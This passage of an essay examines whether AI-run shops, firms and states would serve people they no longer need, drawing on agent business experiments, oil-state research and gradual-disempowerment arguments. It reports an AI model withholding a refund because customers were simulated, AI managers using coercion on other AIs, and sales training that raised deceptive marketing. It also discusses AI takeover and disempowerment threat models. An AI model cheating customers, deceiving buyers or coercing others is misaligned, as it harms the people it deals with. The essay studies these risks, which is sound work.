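The models may also have behaved worse because they knew the people they dealt with weren't real. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. A model that keeps $3 from an imaginary customer might well pay a real one. But GPT-5.5 could have used the same excuse, and it paid every refund.

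GPT-5.5's refunds were good for customers, but they too are a problem for the dependence argument. GPT-5.5 needed sales as much as Opus 4.7 did and apparently had no more to lose by refusing refunds, so its need for customers can't explain why it treated them better. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models differently.

Instructions also affect how agents behave. TechRepublic describes the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test in which AI systems manage other AI systems. When researchers clearly told the managers not to use coercion, the worst behaviour became less common in every model tested. An owner who wants an agent to pay refunds could tell it to, rather than rely on it to work out that refunds are good for business.

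### Shops with real customers

AI agents have been much softer on real customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it lost money.

Much of the money went to its customers. Claudius gave employees discounts, sometimes after they had already bought something, and gave away other items, including a tungsten cube. It also sold goods below cost because it had not looked up what they were worth, and it turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Scottish soft drinks that cost $15. PYMNTS also reports that Claudius for a time told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist, a mistake that could have hurt them.

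Claudius's generosity does not support the dependence argument, because it threatened the business Claudius had to keep running. An agent that looked after customers for the sake of profit would have taken the $100. AI companies train their models to help the people they talk to, which probably explains the discounts better than any plan to win repeat business.

The customers were also unusual. Most worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing what Claudius would agree to. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later talked another of these machines into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real machines, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

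A customer who can argue with the agent may therefore do better than one who only fills in a complaint. But Project Vend used a much older model than the 2026 simulations, so we can't tell from the comparison whether Claudius was kind because its customers were real or because it was bad at business. If the second explanation is right, customers will lose this advantage as models improve. Anthropic has already tried to make Claudius a better shopkeeper. For the project's second phase, it added a system for tracking customers and orders, better stock records and an AI chief executive.

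Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, has a much harder business to run. The shop sells snacks, candles and books in San Francisco's expensive Cow Hollow district, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent would use up Luna's $100,000 in just over 13 months, before wages and stock. Slashdot reported that a visitor in September 2026 found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast.

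Luna needs more customers, but Andon Labs doesn't need the shop to make money. Its founders told Observer that they opened the shop to find out what an AI manager can and can't do. They can learn that even if the shop loses money.

A larger experiment in December 2026 also produced few customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each came up with and ran five real businesses, with $1,000 for each. The businesses included Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs. After 77 hours, the 15 businesses had made 12 sales in total, and all had lost money.

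| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the rules required the agents to make refunds easy and deliver within 24 hours, and banned unsolicited sales messages. The agents made only twelve sales, which is too few to show how they would treat customers in the long run. But the refund rule avoids the main problem in Vending-Bench, because the agents don't have to decide whether a dissatisfied customer is worth keeping.

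### Training a model to win sales

The agents in these tests were told to make a profit, but their developers had not trained them on the results. A company that sells through AI could do such training by rewarding a model whenever a customer buys. Batu El and James Zou of Stanford tried this with simulated customers in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small language models write competing sales pitches from descriptions of real products. The simulated customers chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the customers' choices and comments.

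The training raised sales by 6.3%, but it also raised deceptive marketing by 14%. In a similar experiment with social media posts, engagement rose 7.5% and disinformation nearly tripled. This happened even though the models were instructed to stick to the truth.

A model trained on customers' choices can learn to lie without anyone deliberately rewarding lies. Suppose the description of a phone case doesn't mention water, and one of two pitches calls the case waterproof. If more customers choose that pitch, the model learns to write others like it. Customers' choices strongly influence the model here, unlike the refund complaints in Vending-Bench, but they make it less honest because customers can't test the case before they buy it.

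The simulated customers also never received a product, so they couldn't return it or avoid the seller next time. A company that trained its sales agents on repeat purchases and complaints might get more honest pitches, at least about faults that customers would discover. The phone case advertised as waterproof would probably lose sales once buyers found that it leaked. But a vitamin pill advertised as preventing heart disease could keep selling for decades, because hardly any buyer could tell that the claim was false.

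## What protects people when states and firms no longer depend on them

A government regulator can test health claims that buyers can't check for themselves, and fine sellers who lie. So the law might force an AI-run company to treat people decently even if it didn't need them. But governments have also needed people, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI reduced that need too, governments might have less reason to protect people.

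### Why economies and states serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people to function. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but they have more influence just by being needed. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want the shopper's money, and the shopper has money because an employer needs the shopper's work. If AI did the work instead, the money would by default stop going to workers.

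Governments have also depended on people. Countries that needed skilled workers built schools, and rulers who needed willing soldiers extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. A government with AI police, AI officials and enough tax revenue from AI companies would lose less by ignoring the crowd. Culture could change too. An idea that destroyed the communities that believed in it used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

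This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to faster competitors, and a country may fear its neighbours if it insists on human soldiers. People may also stop learning skills before AI has mastered them. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will have to rely on AI sooner.

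Fixing one institution can put more strain on another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and support everyone who lost their job. Those people could afford food, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become irreversible and even end in extinction, and that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

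*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 critique, objects that the gradual disempowerment argument relies on institutions serving people well enough today to correct their own mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they acknowledge that markets still support human trafficking. The objection does affect the remedies, though, because a plan that relies on voters to restrain AI companies won't work where the government already rigs elections.

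### Losing influence and losing food

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year and people receive 90 of them. Decades later it produces 10,000 units and people receive 180. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to less than 2%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People might live comfortably while most of the economy built data centres for purposes that nobody had chosen. They would be less able to resist being cheated, impoverished, coerced or killed, even though none of these had happened to them.

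In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. If demand from AI companies made land, energy and food four times as expensive, the 180 units would buy only half as much of them as the original 90 did. People might then be unable to afford rent and bread, even if films and medical advice were almost free.

People would not go hungry just because they received a small share of total income, since a baker will sell bread to anyone who can pay for it. The danger is that AI companies could outbid them for land and energy, as in Korinek's model.

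The loss could also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, people in a country that had automated nearly everything would not be permanently disempowered if voters could still shut down the data centres and live without them.

### Critch and Krueger's machine economy

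In an earlier version of the argument, companies do most of the damage. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, imagine idealists setting up self-running companies to make finance or supply chains more efficient. If such companies also took over mining, oil drilling and forestry, they could form a machine-only economy that kept growing. Humanity would then lose its trade leverage, the power to influence companies by refusing to work for them or buy from them.

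People would then be in danger even if no company wanted to hurt them, because humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, and a growing machine economy would use up resources and produce waste. Suppose 1,000 AI-run factories each release 1% of the poison a river can safely absorb. No factory is dangerous by itself, but together they release ten times the safe amount. People with no work or money to withhold could not make the factories stop.

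Critch and Krueger accept that the leading companies might agree to protect the environment and support people for other reasons. But nobody would have designed the economy as a whole, so nobody would have had the job of making it safe. They offer the scenario as a guide for AI research and don't claim it is likely.

The scenario also requires governments to let it happen. A government could close the factories, or tax them and clean up the river. So it matters whether governments that get their money from somewhere else still protect people.

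### Oil money and democracy

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their money without taxing their people's work. Most rely on oil, which brings in a lot of money but takes few workers to produce.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 with its oil exports five years earlier, as a share of GDP. He controlled for its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By his estimate, oil exports at about 45% of GDP, the level in Kuwait or Nigeria, lowered a country's score by 1.5 points.

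New oil also makes a country richer, which tends to make it more democratic, so the net effect is smaller. The table gives Ross's predictions for a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year.

| Yearly income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Ross considers three explanations of how oil wealth might hinder democracy. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less say in how the government runs. They can also spend more on police and soldiers. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

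Exports of food and other farm products did not make countries less democratic. Farming employs many more people for the same export earnings and brings the government less money. This difference fits the claim that a government treats people better when it needs them.

But oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil is no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects test, which essentially compares each country only with itself at other times.

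Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) used data going back to 1800, allowed for lasting differences between countries, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to prevent democracy. It concluded that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on such resources might have suffered politically as a result.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data. No country produced even $100 of oil per person a year before 1918, and only four did so in 1949, so the data from most of the two centuries are of little use for judging oil's effect. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized their oilfields or forced them to accept new contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with oil became democratic about as often as countries without it. After 1980, countries without oil were more than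 twice as likely to become democratic as countries with it. The effect after 1980 also appears in fixed-effects tests.

Andersen and Ross point out that the 53 countries in the other analysis all had natural resources, so it had no countries without resources to compare them with. Most of the 53 became more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy over the same period.

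The timing supports the idea that dependence matters. Most governments of oil-producing countries began to receive large sums that they didn't have to raise from their people in the 1970s, although their countries had produced oil for decades.

Later research supports part of this. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil harms democracy. The evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive is much stronger than the evidence that it weakens existing democracies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that oil has any general effect. They find the problem almost entirely in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and think oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere to last. The history of oil therefore gives more reason to expect AI revenue to keep dictators in power than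 to turn democracies into dictatorships.

### *The Intelligence Curse*

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the example of oil states to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that governments and companies invest in people because it pays. Suppose a year of school costs a government $10,000 and raises a student's earnings by $2,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government eventually collects an extra $24,000. If AI does the work instead, the student doesn't earn the extra money, and the government collects no extra tax to recover its $10,000.

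Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, the average OECD country got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% from oil. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. AI could replace those people, and it would keep improving.

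The comparison is weak in other ways. A government can own an oilfield outright, but AI companies compete with one another, which could lower their prices until most of the benefit went to their customers. Oil states also sell to foreigners who still have jobs. If AI replaced workers everywhere, AI companies would need other buyers.

Oil does not always leave people poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is clearly wrong to list Oman among the oil states where most people live in abject poverty. According to figures that Drago and Laine quote, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, but infant deaths there fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, think that rulers share more when they fear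 a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear.

Norway is a counterexample. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, yet Norway is one of the richest and most democratic countries. It has saved its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government, since Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil.

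Norway shows that a government can share wealth that most of its people did nothing to produce. But the Norwegian government still needs its people for much of its other revenue and to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. No country has yet had a government that doesn't need its people for anything, so we don't know what would happen in one.

### Who would own the machines

People might not need wages if they owned the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, makes this the main objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the income goes to the people who own them. If AI systems earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running a copy, or governments could take more than half of the wages in tax and give the money to people.

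The writer accepts that a small number of owners and officials could end up with power, but doubts that this group would lose it too, because a few dozen people would control the leading countries and AI companies, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of the danger. As long as AI does what its owners intend, the writer thinks a few people seizing or accumulating power is about ten times as likely as everyone losing it.

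Investment income would give most people little protection. To live on $3 a day from savings that earn 5% a year, a person needs about $22,000. If AI raised returns to 20%, about $5,500 would be enough, as long as food and rent didn't become more expensive. But someone with no savings would receive nothing at any rate of return. Owners also need AI managers that obey them, and courts and police to protect their property.

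The writer also describes how even the owners might lose control. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, who prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells the truth. People gradually come to accept that AI may spend some resources on its own aims. Those who object use less AI and fall behind. The writer found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still less likely than a deliberate seizure of power.

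### Law, votes and time to act

The law could make AI-run firms pay for harm to people they don't need. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", corporations that AI agents run but people own. Because an A-corp would have its own assets, a villager whose well it pumped dry could sue it without working out which copy of an AI had ordered the pumping. If the firm had to pay damages, the villager's loss would become a cost to the firm.

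One objection is that such corporations would speed up gradual disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* answers that governments could redistribute some of the gains, especially to people who lost their jobs to automation, and that other losses of influence need political remedies. Protection would then depend on voters and governments that listen to them.

Voters could support measures such as the automation tax. The paper on token taxes recommends that governments tax AI use soon, before they lose their reason to care about their citizens. But a later government could repeal the tax. Drago and Laine also worry that a country that taxed AI heavily to give everyone an income would fall behind its rivals.

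Elections might continue but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. The Alignment Forum writer is less worried, because AI that shared people's interests might govern better than people do. Everyone could also have an AI to represent their own political interests. This would help voters understand what the government was doing, but it wouldn't help them remove a government that ignored elections.

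The same writer thinks people would have time to respond, since they could watch their influence decline and use AI to work out what to do. Sahoo (2026) gives a reason for doubt in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. As *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises the argument, people hand over more decisions because AI is more efficient, and then lose the abilities they would need to take those decisions back. A town that replaced all its doctors with AI could vote to have human doctors again, but training them would take years.

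*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. If the decay of institutions disrupted chip production or power supplies, AI could stop improving while it still depended on people. People would then keep some of their importance, but they would also have to live through the disruption.

### Whether compromise is cheaper than conflict

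Matthew Barnett thinks human wages may eventually fall below subsistence, but he still expects that people could live well alongside AI systems with different goals. An AI that wanted paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. People could live on investments and government support. Conflict is expensive and may fail, so even a powerful AI might prefer to trade, as the United States usually does with small countries that have something it wants.

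Barnett adds that AI systems would need the law for their own contracts and would not want to weaken it by robbing people. Each system would also expect newer ones to overtake it, so it would have a reason to protect the property of those who can no longer defend themselves, just as young workers have a reason to protect pensions.

A simple calculation shows how much people could expect from a compromise. Suppose an AI that attacked would take everything if it won and get nothing if it lost. It does better to compromise if

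share left to people < chance that the AI loses + cost of the conflict

where the cost is a share of all resources.

| Chance that the AI loses | Cost of the conflict | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Barnett's case therefore depends on people keeping some power to defeat an attack or inflict heavy losses on the attacker. Other AI systems could help by opposing an attacker that threatened the law. But if people had almost no power and no allies, the AI would offer them almost nothing. Most people could not survive on 0.2% of the world's land, since farming now uses about a third of it and even housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take about 4%.

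A fair agreement might not last either. If the AI grew stronger every year, it would have less and less reason to honour terms it accepted when it was weak. The comparison with pensions could fail too, because an AI that could give its successors its own goals would no longer need to worry about them. Barnett doubts that any generation of AI could do this perfectly, since even one person's values change over time. He doesn't think peace is certain, and estimates that if transformative AI arrives this century, there is around a 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction.

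### Income and land reserved for people

Korinek proposes giving everyone a regular subsistence income. At $3 a day, this would cost about $8.8 trillion a year for eight billion people, less than a tenth of what the world now produces. The payments would become easier to afford as the economy grew, but they would have to rise if machines pushed up the price of food.

Korinek's second proposal is to reserve some property rights for humans. The law could set aside farmland and energy that machines could not buy at any price. A village with reserved fields could still feed itself even if land elsewhere became a hundred times more expensive. Korinek also suggests steering technological progress, which could mean favouring machines that need less land and energy.

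The dependence argument doesn't apply to people who have nothing to sell. A guaranteed income and reserved land would protect them, but only if somebody enforces the rules against those who would profit from breaking them. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota and other Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the government took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation, but they did not get the Black Hills back.
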